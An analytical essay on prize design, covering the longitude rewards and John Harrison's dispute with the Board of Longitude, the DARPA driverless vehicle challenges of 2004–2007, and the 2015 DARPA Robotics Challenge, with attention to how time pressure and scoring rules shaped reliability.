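The observations of Jupiter's moons still put Barbados about 8.8 miles from its true position, according to HPDST's *Second Trial of John Harrison's H.4 to the West Indies*, an extract from a 1966 biography of Harrison. That was almost as large as the watch's apparent error. But even if the two errors had added up, the watch would have been about 18 miles out, comfortably within the 30-mile limit. Unlike at Jamaica, the uncertainties were too small to change the result.

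The voyage home could have roughly doubled the evidence. Harrison's side claimed that H4 gained only 54 seconds over the 156 days of the round trip, but the Board had arranged no safeguards against tampering on the way back, so the figure had no official standing.

In February 1765 the Board confirmed that the watch had kept time within the strictest limits set in 1714, but it still did not pay the £20,000.

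### The Moon as a clock

By then Harrison had a rival. Maskelyne had also gone to Barbados to test tables by the German astronomer Tobias Mayer, which were meant to let any ship tell the time by the Moon. The Moon moves about half a degree an hour relative to the Sun and stars. A navigator measures the angle between the Moon and the Sun or a star, looks up the Greenwich time at which the tables predict that angle, and compares it with the local time. Sailors called this the method of lunar distances.

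The angle has to be measured extremely precisely. The Moon takes two minutes to move a sixtieth of a degree, and two minutes of time corresponds to half a degree of longitude, so an error of a sixtieth of a degree in the angle produces the largest longitude error the top reward allowed. Harrison insisted that the best observers, even on land, often disagreed by more than that. He quoted the French astronomer La Caille, who wrote in 1755 that nobody should expect to get within two degrees at sea. Harrison added that the Moon was too close to the Sun for six days a month, and that on 13 other days the navigator had to use a star and needed to see the horizon at night, which was next to impossible. By his count, that left 11 days a month, weather permitting. He was attacking a competitor, but his objections are specific and some are facts about the Moon.

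The lunar method had advantages, however. Works in Progress argues that Maskelyne knew from his own voyages that it worked and that it cost far less than a watch. A lunar observation might be badly out on any given night, but its errors did not build up from night to night. A watch started out excellent but drifted further from the correct time every week, and if it stopped in mid-ocean it could no longer give the longitude. Because the methods failed in different ways, a careful captain would want both. Maskelyne concluded in 1767 that Harrison's watch would be useful alongside lunar observations, and Harrison noted that the lunar method needed a good watch anyway.

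Parliament paid for both. In 1765 it awarded money to Mayer and to the mathematician Leonhard Euler for their work on the lunar method, and it authorised the Commissioners to publish the *Nautical Almanac*, a yearly book of tables that spared navigators much of the calculation. Harrison reckoned that the lunar method had cost the public at least £6,600 without a proper trial, and he had a point that the two methods were held to uneven standards. But because the Commissioners could make partial awards, success by one method didn't shut out the other, as it would have under a strict winner-take-all rule.

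### The terms of 1765

The law of May 1765 also changed what Harrison had to do. Royal Museums Greenwich's *Proposal by the Board of Longitude to pay John Harrison* summarises the plan behind it. He would get £7,500 for explaining how the watch worked and handing over his timekeepers, bringing his total to £10,000 with the £2,500 from 1762. He would get the other £10,000 only after further timekeepers had been made and had proved accurate to half a degree on trial.

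Harrison thought this was a breach of contract. He read the 1714 Act as naming one final test, a voyage to the West Indies within the limits, and the Commissioners had certified that he had passed it. He asked why Parliament had specified a trial at all if the Commissioners had always had the power to add conditions. He also said, though only his word supports it, that he had asked before the Barbados voyage for a written promise of payment if the watch succeeded, and that Lord Sandwich, presiding over the Board, told William this would be "mere Tautology" because the instructions for the voyage already implied it. Harrison wanted a court to decide whether the contract had been broken, but the new law made that impossible.

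Viscount Barrington, who sat on the Board as Treasurer of the Navy, had to put the Commissioners' case to a sceptical House of Commons. Cambridge Digital Library's *The Barrington Papers* explains that he told the House the Board did not doubt the result at Barbados. But the Commissioners did not understand how the watch worked or know whether anyone could make another. One watch had made one good official voyage. If Harrison had died the next day, the country might have paid £20,000 for a single superb instrument that could serve only one ship.

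The Commissioners had the better argument about the evidence. Parliament had offered the money for a method, and a watch that only one man could make hardly qualified. The success at Barbados also did not show how well the next watch would perform or what it would cost. The title of the 1714 Act referred to "discovering" the longitude, which could mean disclosing it as well as finding it, so Works in Progress argues that the reward was always partly meant to bring secrets into the open.

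Harrison had the better argument about the rules. The Commissioners could have asked for a copy made by a second watchmaker in 1737, when they first paid him, or in 1762, when they ordered another voyage, but they asked only after he had passed. They also left the new conditions vague. Harrison complained that they took seven months to say how many watches he must make and another eleven to propose a way of testing them. In April 1767 they proposed ten months of tests under Maskelyne and two more on a ship anchored off Kent, without assuring him that success would satisfy them.

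Historians are less inclined than Harrison was to see bad faith in this. In *Launching the Eighteenth-Century Search for Longitude* (2025), Baker, Dunn and colleagues describe the original legislation as open-ended and revisable, and say that Parliament never intended to create a standing board. The officials invented their procedures as they went. In *The Birth of the Board of Longitude* (2025), Baker, Dunn and colleagues argue that the dispute with Harrison and the claims of rival schemes were largely what turned the Commissioners into a real institution, with regular meetings and a secretary.

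### Ten months in a window

Harrison took H4 apart in front of six experts and Maskelyne in August 1765, explained it under oath and received his £7,500 that October. The Board kept the watch and in May 1766 sent it to the Royal Observatory at Greenwich, where Maskelyne, who had become Astronomer Royal the year before, tested it until the following March.

In principle, this was the best test of reliability in the longitude trials, because ten months was as long as several voyages and included both summer and winter weather, while a trip to the West Indies took six weeks in mostly warm seas. H4 did poorly. Maskelyne's *An account of the going of Mr John Harrison's watch* (1767) concluded that nobody could rely on H4 to keep the longitude within one degree over a six-week voyage, or within half a degree for more than a fortnight. In freezing temperatures, it might stay within half a degree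 for only a few days.

Much of this depended on how Maskelyne treated the watch's rate. H4 was gaining nearly 20 seconds a day when it arrived, which adds up to about 14 minutes over six weeks, or three and a half degrees of longitude. Harrison explained that he had changed the rate during an experiment in 1765, before he learned that he would have to give up the watch, and that the Board had never asked what the new rate was. Maskelyne compared the first six weeks with true time without allowing for a steady gain, and Harrison rightly called this comparison meaningless.

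For the later periods, Maskelyne compared each six weeks with the six before. Harrison objected to that too, but it's close to what a navigator does when he measures the watch's rate in port and relies on it during the voyage. Harrison preferred a single rate of about 17 seconds a day, taken either from six quiet weeks in July and August or from an average over most of the test. He said that with either figure the watch stayed within the limits for any six weeks, leaving out severe cold and the periods when Maskelyne had placed it in unnatural positions. The July and August figure is a fair basis for judging the later months, but the average isn't, because it includes weeks that a departing navigator could not yet know about. Harrison did not print his calculations.

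Harrison also complained about the set-up. Maskelyne kept the watch in a glass-lidded box on a window seat facing south-east, while the thermometer meant to show its temperature was in a shady part of the room. On a sunny day the watch could have been much hotter than the thermometer showed, so we can't tell from the data how sensitive it was to heat. Harrison conceded that he had never tested the watch at freezing point, but he thought it never got that cold between a ship's decks.

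Maskelyne checked the watch against a clock that he alone had charge of, and according to Harrison, the retired naval officers who came to witness the winding were sometimes barely able to climb the hill. Harrison believed that Maskelyne stood to gain financially from the lunar method. A note in Barrington's papers that Commissioners could not win the reward weakens the charge, but Maskelyne had staked much of his career on the lunar method. Nothing in the pamphlet proves that he interfered with the watch. A neutral tester, or a second clock in somebody else's keeping, would have made it much harder to accuse him.

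The surviving record doesn't settle the question either. Cambridge Digital Library's *Confirmed minutes of the Board of Longitude, 1737-1779* warns that the Board's minutes are often based on one person's notes, in many cases Maskelyne's. Harrison wrote the main account on the other side.

### Kendall's copy

The Board commissioned the watchmaker Larcum Kendall, one of the six experts who had seen H4 taken apart, to copy it. Harrison complained that Kendall was paid in advance and did not have to guarantee that the copy would run at all. Kendall finished it in 1770, and Gould calls it an almost exact copy, if anything better made than the original.

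Captain James Cook took Kendall's watch on his second voyage, from 1772 to 1775, through Antarctic cold and tropical heat. He was sceptical at first but came to call it "our trusty friend, the Watch". This is far stronger evidence of a dependable method than the Barbados trial, because a different maker built the watch and it ran for three years in conditions that nobody had chosen to suit it. It also suggests that the weakness in cold weather that Maskelyne reported was not built into the design. However, Kendall was an expert working from the original, and his success did not show that an ordinary workshop could do the same. It also did not help Harrison, because his dispute with the Board was over before Cook came home.

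Harrison and his son made one more timekeeper, H5, in 1770. King George III took up their cause and had H5 tested at his private observatory at Kew, where its total error over ten weeks was four and a half seconds. The Board declined to count the trial because it was unofficial. Harrison petitioned the House of Commons in 1772, and the next year, when he was 80, Parliament voted him "a further reward" for the timekeeper and for disclosing its principles, according to The Huntington's catalogue entry for the 1773 Act. Royal Museums Greenwich describes his compensation as generous, though less than he thought he was owed. The Board never certified that he had met the conditions of 1765.

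### How much did the prize itself do?

Advocates of inducement prizes usually cite the longitude rewards as their historical example, and the modern Longitude Prize on antimicrobial resistance is named after the rewards. Economic historians are more cautious. Khan warns that people often justify innovation policies with historical cases that nobody has examined closely.

Works in Progress argues that the case has been misread and that the £20,000 reward did very little. Mayer was born nine years after the Act and told the Admiralty about his tables only 41 years into the contest, after his friends urged him to. It credits instead the steady small grants that kept Harrison at work for three decades, which made the Board more like a research funder than a modern prize. A Navy Office account of January 1765, in the collection of Royal Museums Greenwich, puts total spending on longitude experiments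 at £8,500, less than half the top reward.

This probably goes too far in Harrison's case. He came to London looking for the reward as well as for support, and in 1767 he wrote that he had spent nearly forty years of his life on the faith of an Act of Parliament. He was demanding payment at the time, but grants alone seem unlikely to have kept him going for so long. The promise of £20,000 may have attracted him, while the grants let him take his time.

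In *Prizes, patents and the search for longitude* (2017), Burton and Nicholas reach a similar view using data on a wider group, the inventors of marine chronometers. They argue that the prize drew in key inventors and that the progress payments helped to pay for their research. Patents, which the Act did not forbid, encouraged inventors to disclose what they had found. In an earlier version with the same title (2015), Nicholas reported that the timing of the Board's payments had no systematic effect on how many people entered the field or took out patents. The two findings are compatible, because a grant can help an inventor continue without drawing others into the field.

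Nicholas also found that patents on chronometers increased after the Board's time, as makers kept refining the design. Those refinements addressed the price, which no trial had measured. Harrison guessed in 1767 that watches like his might sell for about £100 within a few years, or perhaps £70 if he could simplify them. Chronometers remained very expensive, and ships adopted them slowly. They became common only at the start of the 1800s, once other clockmakers had found simpler and cheaper ways to build them.

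## What happened when DARPA paid the fastest driverless vehicle, and then added traffic rules?

Parliament ran the longitude contest only once, so nobody can say how it would have gone under different rules. DARPA ran its driverless vehicle contest three times between March 2004 and November 2007, and changed the rules for the third. The first two contests offered a prize for the fastest vehicle to complete a desert course. The third took place on city streets and counted traffic violations against the score.

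### Seven miles

DARPA's *Grand Challenge Rules* of April 2003 offered $1 million to the team whose vehicle drove a desert route between Los Angeles and Las Vegas fastest, within a ten-hour limit. Second place would earn nothing. This was a tournament, since all the vehicles drove on the same day, and it rewarded speed in the test. But if nobody won, DARPA planned to repeat the contest about once a year until its authority to pay prizes lapsed in 2007, so a team that expected to be ready only in 2006 risked losing the prize to an earlier winner.

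Speed counted only for vehicles that finished, and the rules made finishing hard. No human could help a vehicle, and officials would disqualify one that left the marked corridor or reached certain points too late. DARPA also wanted to exclude crude solutions, such as a vehicle large enough to drive in a straight line and crush whatever lay in its way. The chief judge could change the rules at any time to shut out an entry that might win without showing intelligent driving.

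Fifteen vehicles attempted the route in March 2004, and the best covered about seven of the 142 miles. According to the *Scientific American* account that DARPA (2006) quoted in its report to Congress, one vehicle hit a fence, another went into reverse when it met some sagebrush, and some never moved. The best vehicle, from Carnegie Mellon University, ended its run by taking a hairpin turn slightly too fast, but the other failures in that account had little to do with speed. *Autonomous Driving in Traffic*, by the Carnegie Mellon engineers Urmson, Baker and colleagues (2009), adds that the leading vehicles had kept up speeds that nobody had demonstrated before.

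### A speed contest with speed limits

DARPA tried again in October 2005, with $2 million for the fastest vehicle to complete a 132-mile course within ten hours. Each section of the course had a speed limit, which reduced the room for reckless driving. The limits ranged from 10 mph where DARPA thought faster driving unsafe to 40 mph on a dry lake bed. A winner had to average at least 13 mph to meet the deadline, and could average only about 22 mph without breaking the limits, which meant a drive of about six hours.

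DARPA had kept the surrounding area closed since late July and gave teams the exact route two hours before the start, so nobody could rehearse the course or tune a vehicle to particular bends.

DARPA also did much more checking beforehand. The 2003 rules had allowed one day to inspect the vehicles and watch them drive. In 2005, DARPA received applications from 195 teams. Its staff watched videos of the vehicles, then visited 118 teams and put each vehicle through three runs on a course of about 200 metres. They invited 43 teams to an eight-day qualifying event at a California speedway, where a 2.5-mile course included a steep hill and a tunnel that blocked GPS signals. Twenty-three teams finished at least one run, and only five finished all three. DARPA then sent the 23 best performers to the race.

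The qualifying judges considered whether vehicles stayed on course and avoided obstacles, as well as their times. *Stanley* (Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues, 2006) reports that Stanford's entry, a modified Volkswagen of the same name, was not the fastest vehicle but was the only one to clear all 50 gates on every run. DARPA gave it the second starting place, ahead of Carnegie Mellon's slightly faster Sandstorm.

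All this cost DARPA about $7.8 million on top of the prize, nearly four times what it paid the winner.

Five of the 23 vehicles finished, four of them within the time limit. Stanford's Stanley won in 6 hours and 53 minutes, averaging 19.1 mph. Carnegie Mellon's Sandstorm was about 11 minutes slower, followed by the university's other entry, H1ghlander, and a vehicle from a Louisiana insurance company. The fifth finisher, a 30,000-pound truck called TerraMax, averaged 10.2 mph and completed the route the next morning. Stanford received the whole $2 million prize, and Carnegie Mellon received nothing. DARPA's official time for Stanley and Stanford's own figure differ by 50 seconds, too little to affect the result.

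Most vehicles still did badly. The median vehicle covered 26 miles, even though all had passed three stages of selection. DARPA reported that the best teams in qualifying also did well in the race, so the checks were useful for ranking vehicles, but passing them did not mean a vehicle would reliably finish.

### How fast to drive

A speed prize doesn't always encourage a team to take risks. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a cautious setting gives a vehicle a 60% chance of finishing in seven hours, and a faster setting gives it a 45% chance of finishing in six and a half. If no rival is likely to finish, the cautious setting is better. But if a rival has more than a one-in-four chance of finishing between those two times, the cautious vehicle wins less than 45% of the time, and the faster setting is better. So the pressure to drive fast is weakest when no team can yet finish, as was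 the case after 2004, and it grows as the field improves.

Stanford's team left much of the choice of speed to the software in its vehicle, Stanley, which computed three recommended speeds and always drove at the lowest. The first came from DARPA's limits, with a cap on sideways force in bends. The second depended on how steep and rough the ground was, and the third dropped when equipment such as the satellite positioning failed. To set the rule for rough ground, the team recorded how a human driver slowed on it. After a hard jolt, Stanley slowed at once and regained speed gradually, because ruts often occur close together.

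Stanley drove 68% of the course at the speed its software had calculated before the start. It went slower on most of the rest because the ground was rough or its camera could not confirm a clear road far enough ahead. The lasers that detected obstacles reached only about 25 metres, which alone would have limited safe driving to 25 mph. Thrun and colleagues estimate that without the camera Stanley would have needed about 7 hours and 5 minutes, and might have lost to Sandstorm. Here, the reward for speed encouraged better sensing, and a vehicle that can sense further ahead is safer at any given speed.

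The length of the course also pushed teams towards reliability. Stanford tracked the average distance between failures serious enough that a human driver had to step in. That distance rose from about one mile in December 2004 to 20 miles by July 2005. If failures happen at random, a vehicle that averages 20 miles between them will complete a 2.5-mile qualifying run almost nine times in ten, but 132 miles only about once in 700 attempts. A team that wanted an even chance of finishing needed an average of about 190 miles between failures. Stanley drove its last 418 miles before qualifying without such a failure, including a single run of 200 miles.

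Before the race, Stanford's vehicle, Stanley, had driven more than 1,200 miles by itself, and the team had stopped changing the design well in advance. The team also removed a radar that had worked well in tests, because its software sometimes stalled a computer. Carnegie Mellon tested even more, with its robots covering over 3,500 km (about 2,200 miles) of desert trails before they completed the race, according to *A Robust Approach to High-Speed Navigation for Unrehearsed Desert Terrain* (Urmson, Anhalt and colleagues, 2006).

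Stanley's winning run had flaws that added little to its time. Its laser data stalled 17 times, which put phantom obstacles in its map, and it swerved sharply for four of them, once driving briefly along the bank beside the track. The team says the vehicle was never in danger. On the narrowest mountain pass, however, Stanley drove on average 66 cm to the right of the centre of DARPA's corridor, and the team suspects that following the centre line would have been fatal in many places. Under DARPA's scoring, a swerve meant only a few lost seconds, whether or not there was a drop beside the road.

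### Turning violations into minutes

The third contest, the Urban Challenge of 2007, took place on the streets of a former air force base in Victorville, California. In its announcement, DARPA (2006) required vehicles to "safely complete" a 60-mile course in under six hours. It also promised second and third prizes, which it had raised to $1 million and $500,000 by the time of the race. The first prize was $2 million. Unlike in the earlier contests, DARPA also gave some teams research funding.

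The Urban Challenge was still a timed race, but DARPA converted penalties for mistakes or dangerous behaviour into extra time (Fletcher, Teller and colleagues, 2008, *The MIT–Cornell Collision and Why It Happened*). A four-hour run with 20 minutes of penalties would therefore rank below a clean run of four and a quarter hours. A team could still decide that a small violation was worth the time it saved, much as DARPA's later AI Cyber Challenge let teams trade speed against accuracy. In serious cases, officials could eliminate a vehicle for an unsafe or illegal manoeuvre. According to Route Fifty's *CMU team takes charge at Urban Challenge*, 150 officials judged the vehicles with copies of the California Driver Handbook.

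DARPA could also pause any vehicle by radio, which stopped that vehicle's clock. According to the Stanford Racing Team's *Race Log*, officials paused the team's new car, Junior, 11 times for a total of 78 minutes. Without this rule, a team would have lost time at every safety stop because of where its car happened to be.

In 2004, a slow vehicle risked removal if it missed a deadline along the route, and in 2007 a car could fail a qualifying test just by waiting at a junction for longer than the rules allowed. DARPA's staff tested 35 teams in the 2007 qualifying rounds on merging into traffic, on parking and avoiding obstacles, and on taking turns at four-way stops. Junior merged well but failed the merging test because a software bug sometimes made it wait too long before turning into an empty road. DARPA let the team repeat the test, and Junior passed with three clean loops in just over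 three minutes.

Eleven teams reached the final on 3 November, and their cars shared the streets with 30 cars driven by professionals. Officials had removed almost half the driverless vehicles by mid-morning. They stopped TerraMax moments before it drove into a building, and they withdrew a University of Central Florida car that had pulled into a carport. Six teams finished, but the cars from Cornell, MIT and the University of Pennsylvania needed some human help.

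Carnegie Mellon won with Boss, a Chevrolet Tahoe that had driven itself more than 3,000 km in testing and competition. Boss planned the fastest route to each checkpoint and drove at up to 30 mph. If nobody moved at a junction, it waited ten seconds and then crept forward at 5 mph or less. When a manoeuvre failed, its software tried the least risky alternative first and tried riskier ones only if that failed too. The software used these recovery routines 17 times during the final, and the first attempt worked 14 times. Boss still made two unnecessary U-turns and drove two extra miles.

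Boss finished about 19 minutes faster than Stanford's Junior and 26 minutes faster than Virginia Tech's Odin. Stanford's team said that both Boss and Junior had driven skilfully, and that Boss won because it averaged about a mile an hour faster. Traffic penalties seem to have kept the leading cars within the rules, and speed then decided their order.

### Who crossed the line first?

DARPA has published two conflicting accounts of the finish. According to its event page as of January 2009, Junior crossed the line first, at 1:43 pm, with a run time of just over four hours, and Boss followed a minute later. According to its current page, Boss crossed first at 1:43 pm and Junior arrived 19 minutes later.

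The older version is almost certainly right. The Stanford team wrote in its log that afternoon, before DARPA announced the results, that Junior crossed first. The log also gives Junior's run time as 4 hours and 5 minutes, which matches the older page. The 19 minutes on the current page is the gap between the two cars' run times, and somebody probably mistook it for the gap between their arrivals.

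The order of arrival didn't decide the prize in either race, because cars started at different times and officials subtracted pauses from their times. According to Popular Science's *Live Reports from the 2005 Darpa Grand Challenge* (2005), H1ghlander reached the finish about ten minutes before Sandstorm but had the slower time. H1ghlander also overshot the chequered flag by 20 feet.

### Two robots at a junction

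The low-speed collision between MIT's car, Talos, and Cornell's, Skynet, is the best-documented failure of the three contests. The two teams combined their cars' data to work out what had gone wrong.

Skynet reached the junction first. Its software had drawn the lane from DARPA's map points, and on this tight turn the lane ran so close to concrete barriers that small sensor errors made the path look blocked. Skynet braked repeatedly, and when a false obstacle appeared in its data, it reversed almost to the stop line.

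Talos, MIT's car, came up behind Skynet and the official car following it. A bug had made the lane in Talos's map three metres too wide, so it drove round the official car instead of queuing. Its software classed an object as moving only above 3 metres a second (about 7 mph), because a lower threshold made buildings and fences look like traffic. Skynet was slower than that, so Talos treated it as a group of fixed obstacles and steered past. Skynet's software had ignored Talos because Talos was outside the lane, and Skynet set off at about half the threshold speed just as Talos cut in front. The cars touched at walking pace, suffered minor scrapes and went on to finish.

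Fletcher and colleagues trace the collision mostly to difficult trade-offs in sensing and planning, and they don't blame time pressure. But the contest had influenced the design of both cars. MIT's software originally tried to recognise vehicles. After it briefly lost track of a car on one run and took its turn at a junction too early, the team switched to sorting objects into moving and stationary, and that scheme failed in the collision. Both teams had also tuned their cars to get into their lane quickly, because one of DARPA's qualifying tests put them in the path of heavy oncoming traffic. That tuning worked less well on the one-way road where the cars collided, which had no oncoming traffic.

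Slower driving doesn't seem to have been safer. Fletcher and colleagues list seven collisions and close calls between robots in the final. Talos was involved in five, and Boss and Junior in none. MIT and Cornell compiled the list partly from their own cars' data, so it probably misses incidents elsewhere on the course. Still, the list fits the impressions in MIT Technology Review's *MIT Comes in Fourth at Urban Challenge, Plays by Different Rules* (2007), which contrasts the confident driving of Boss and Junior with the jerky, hesitant driving of Talos.

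The same article suggests one reason for the difference. The leaders of the winning teams said they had programmed satellite coordinates along the course into their cars once they knew the route. John Leonard, who led the MIT team, said he hadn't realised DARPA would allow this, and MIT's car, Talos, relied mainly on its own sensors. The winners' smooth driving is therefore weaker evidence of how well they would have managed on unfamiliar streets.

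### What else changed between the contests

| | 2004 | 2005 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course | 142 miles of desert | 132 miles of desert | Up to 60 miles of streets with traffic |
| Prizes | $1 million | $2 million | $2 million, $1 million and $500,000 |
| Ranking | Time | Time | Time plus penalties |
| Starters | 15 | 23 | 11 |
| Finishers | 0 | 5, one over the time limit | 6, three with human help |

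The biggest improvement, from a best run of seven miles to five finishers, came while DARPA still ranked finishers only by speed. Rewarding speed is therefore at least compatible with a large gain in reliability, though the reward may not have caused the gain. Teams had 19 more months and a year's experience, 35 of them came back, and the larger prize and publicity drew in many new ones. DARPA also chose a different route and screened entrants more strictly, and sensors and software were improving anyway.

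The 2007 contest is even harder to compare. DARPA introduced penalties and extra prizes at the same time as traffic, research funding and a different kind of course, and some of the strongest teams had been through both desert races. The higher share of finishers could reflect any of these, or the choice of only 11 starters from 89 applicants. DARPA also never ran a contest in which time didn't count, so we can't tell whether the cars would have driven better without a clock. Each final was also run only once, and a repeat might have produced a different winner.

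The contests had another benefit that the rankings don't show. Team DAD's vehicle covered only 26 miles in 2005 and won nothing, but it carried a new kind of spinning laser sensor. Velodyne, the company behind the team, developed the sensor further, and both Boss and Talos used it two years later.

### From the contests to public roads

Urmson and colleagues acknowledged that the Urban Challenge didn't test Boss with pedestrians, traffic lights, hostile drivers or bumper-to-bumper traffic. Engineers also lacked a reliable way for a car to detect its own faults and a method of validating such complex software before putting it on the road. During the event, officials in following cars were ready to stop any robot that looked dangerous, and they did so in some of the seven incidents.

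Sebastian Thrun, who led the Stanford team, started Google's self-driving car project in 2009, and Chris Urmson of Carnegie Mellon joined it. The project became Waymo, which opened driverless rides to the general public in Phoenix in 2020, 13 years after Boss won. Much of the difference between a contest winner and a public service was the amount of driving. The finishers of the 2005 and 2007 races together covered about 1,000 miles in competition, far too few to compare a robot with human drivers, who usually go many thousands of miles between crashes that injure someone.

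Waymo now has enough miles to make that comparison. In its own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026). The cars still have trouble with unusual situations. California barred them from freeways that month after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic, according to the same article. Waymo said that nobody was hurt, and it paused driverless freeway rides across the country. By the end of November it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix, according to Carscoops in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (November 2026).

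## Did time pressure cause the failures at the DARPA Robotics Challenge?

DARPA's vehicle contests ranked the finishers by time. Its next big contest, the Robotics Challenge, was for robots that could work in disaster areas. It ranked teams by how many tasks their robots completed and used time only to break ties. DARPA created the contest because existing robots had done little to limit the damage from the 2011 accident at the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan. Twenty-three teams competed in the finals in Pomona, California, on 5 and 6 June 2015.

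Each robot had an hour to attempt eight tasks: drive a small utility vehicle, get out of it, open a door and go through, turn a valve, cut a hole in a wall, do a task that DARPA had kept secret, cross rubble, and climb four steps. Each task was worth one point however clumsily the robot did it, and at least one robot earned the point for getting out of the vehicle by falling out.

The organisers' official account, included in *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals* (Spenko, Buerger and Iagnemma, 2018), explains how the clock worked. Each team had one run a day, and only the better run counted. Time was used to break ties, but it was counted only up to the last point scored, so a team lost nothing by trying another task and failing. If people had to step in, for example to lift a fallen robot, the team had to wait at least ten minutes before continuing. The winning robot averaged about five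 and a half minutes per task, so the minimum wait was nearly as long as two tasks.

| Rank | Team | Points | Time (min:sec) | Prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | KAIST (South Korea) | 8 | 44:28 | $2 million |
| 2 | IHMC Robotics (Florida) | 8 | 50:26 | $1 million |
| 3 | Tartan Rescue (Carnegie Mellon) | 8 | 55:15 | $500,000 |
| 4 | NimbRo Rescue (Germany) | 7 | 34:00 | None |
| 5 | RoboSimian (NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory) | 7 | 47:59 | None |
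| 6 | MIT | 7 | 50:25 | None |
| 7 | WPI-CMU | 7 | 56:06 | None |

Completion time decided the order of the three prizewinners, but speed could not make up for a missed task. NimbRo Rescue finished seven tasks in 34 minutes, faster than any other team, but won no prize because its robot did not attempt the stairs.

The one-hour limit probably put more pressure on most teams than the tie-break did. Tartan Rescue finished with less than five minutes left, and one of WPI-CMU's runs ended about 30 seconds before the limit. The radio link also made it harder to work quickly. Operators could not see their robots directly, and during the four "indoor" tasks they got a detailed view only in one-second bursts between blackouts of up to 30 seconds. The blackouts grew shorter during the run and stopped after about 45 minutes, so operators who hurried early on had the least information. DARPA designed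 the blackouts to favour robots that needed little supervision.

### The fast team and the careful team

Carnegie Mellon University was involved in two of the teams. Tartan Rescue's robot, CHIMP, had tank-like tracks on its arms and legs, and people expected it not to fall. WPI-CMU, a joint team with Worcester Polytechnic Institute, used Atlas, a two-legged humanoid that Boston Dynamics built and DARPA lent to several teams. CHIMP fell and had two very different runs, while WPI-CMU's robot stayed upright and performed about the same on both days.

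Some people argued that CHIMP would not have fallen if it had gone as slowly as the WPI-CMU team's robot. CHIMP's operators were trying to get a good time, while the WPI-CMU team aimed to complete tasks without rushing. Atkeson, Babu and colleagues wrote *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?* partly to settle this dispute.

On Friday, CHIMP got stuck while leaving the vehicle and toppled back into it, then fell sideways in the doorway. IEEE Spectrum thought the robot had been unstable when it moved its leg tracks. CHIMP had an automatic routine for getting up, but it was wedged against the door frame. Its operators had to move its limbs by remote control until it flopped onto its belly, and the routine then got it up. The fall had damaged its right hand, so it cut the wall with its left, according to Popular Science's *For Autonomous Robots, The School of Hard Knocks Is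 In Session*. It slipped back down the stairs twice before reaching the top.

This was CHIMP's best run, and it put Tartan Rescue in first place overnight. According to WRVO (2015), getting up took more than five minutes. A reset would have taken at least ten, and CHIMP finished with only four minutes and 45 seconds to spare. With a reset, it might well have run out of time on the stairs, and the $500,000 would then probably have gone to NimbRo Rescue. CHIMP was the only robot in the finals to get up unaided after a fall, so here the reset penalty rewarded a useful kind of reliability.

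CHIMP did much worse on Saturday. Speed may have contributed, but Atkeson and colleagues understood that the robot lost its radio link during several tasks, including the drive, and crashed the vehicle. They point out that it could easily have been programmed to stop by itself.

The WPI-CMU team described its own approach as "slow and steady". Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, in *No Falls, No Resets*, explain that the robot took one 40 cm step every four seconds, about a quarter of the speed at which it could walk reliably. The slow pace let the operators pause it at any point. The team also wrote software to detect a coming fall, which continually estimated where the robot would have to put its foot to stop itself from toppling:

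x + v√(h/g) + Δ

Here x is the position of the robot's centre of mass over the ground, v is its velocity, h is its height and g is the acceleration due to gravity. The last term, Δ, accounts for anything pushing on the robot. If the centre of mass is one metre up and drifting at 10 cm a second, the middle term is about 3 cm. When the estimated point came too close to the edge of the area around the robot's feet, the software froze the robot so an operator could deal with the problem.

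On Friday the operators noticed a bad step on the rubble and stopped the robot before it fell. On Saturday, as the robot began to cut the wall, its right forearm failed, which wedged the drill and pushed the robot backwards. The software froze it in time, and the operators recovered it and continued.

WPI-CMU scored seven points on each day, 14 of a possible 16. It failed to cut the wall both times, because of a program design error on one day and the broken forearm on the other. Neither failure had much to do with walking pace. Pace would have mattered if the drill had worked, because eight points in 56:06 would still have left the team 51 seconds behind Tartan Rescue. Part of that delay was bad luck, since the radio link failed for at least six minutes on Saturday at a point where it should have worked normally, and DARPA did not stop the clock.

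### What the comparison can show

The two robots differed in much more than speed. CHIMP had tracks and could push straight through loose debris, while WPI-CMU's robot walked over tilted concrete blocks. IHMC and MIT are better comparisons for WPI-CMU because they also used Atlas robots. WPI-CMU had expected the other Atlas teams to go too fast, and both made operator errors on Friday. MIT's robot broke a forearm in a fall, skipped the wall task and did worse on Saturday because the damage was hard to repair. IHMC's robot fell twice on Friday, but after repairs it completed all eight tasks on Saturday and came second. Of the three teams, WPI-CMU was the careful one and had the most consistent pair of runs, but it ranked lowest.

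That was partly because DARPA counted only each team's better run. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cautious team always scores seven, while a bold team scores eight in 40% of its runs and four in the rest. The bold team averages only 5.6 points, but in two attempts it has a 64% chance of scoring at least one eight and beating the cautious team. If DARPA had added the scores from both runs, CHIMP would have needed at least six points on Saturday to match WPI-CMU's total.

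The same rule gave Tartan Rescue a reason to hurry on Saturday. The team already had the maximum eight points, so only a faster run could improve its position, and a bad run would not count against it. CHIMP's inconsistency is therefore weak evidence about how it would have performed if every run had counted.

### Hurried operators, slow robots

Atkeson and colleagues also asked all the teams to report what had gone wrong in their runs, and many did. The researchers found no evidence that any robot had made an error or fallen because it moved too fast. But trying to do the tasks quickly caused trouble for the operators, and all six top teams had a major operator error that led to a fall, a reset, a long delay or a failed task.

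The organisers' account supports the first finding. The robots mostly moved so slowly that momentum hardly affected their balance. An unathletic person could do the whole course in about two minutes, some 20 times faster than the winner. The organisers thought this caution came from their rules, which put completing tasks ahead of speed. But Atkeson and colleagues also report that several wheeled and tracked robots fell or nearly fell, and that many of these needed to account for momentum. This is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that fast movement caused no falls.

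The evidence about operators is suggestive but thin. Nobody measured how rushed the operators were, or compared the same operators with and without a clock. The teams volunteered their reports, and a team may find it easier to blame haste than poor design. Atkeson and his co-authors also belonged to WPI-CMU, one side of the dispute. The six teams they cite for operator errors are the six that finished above their own, and they give no comparable count for the teams below. In the later version of their paper, which Spenko and colleagues include, Atkeson and his co-authors call their observations anecdotal because there were so few teams and the robots were so different.

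Chance also played a large part. The organisers recorded 26 falls, more than one for every two runs, and they say ten or more runs per team would have given a more trustworthy ranking. That many runs would have extended the event from two days to two weeks.

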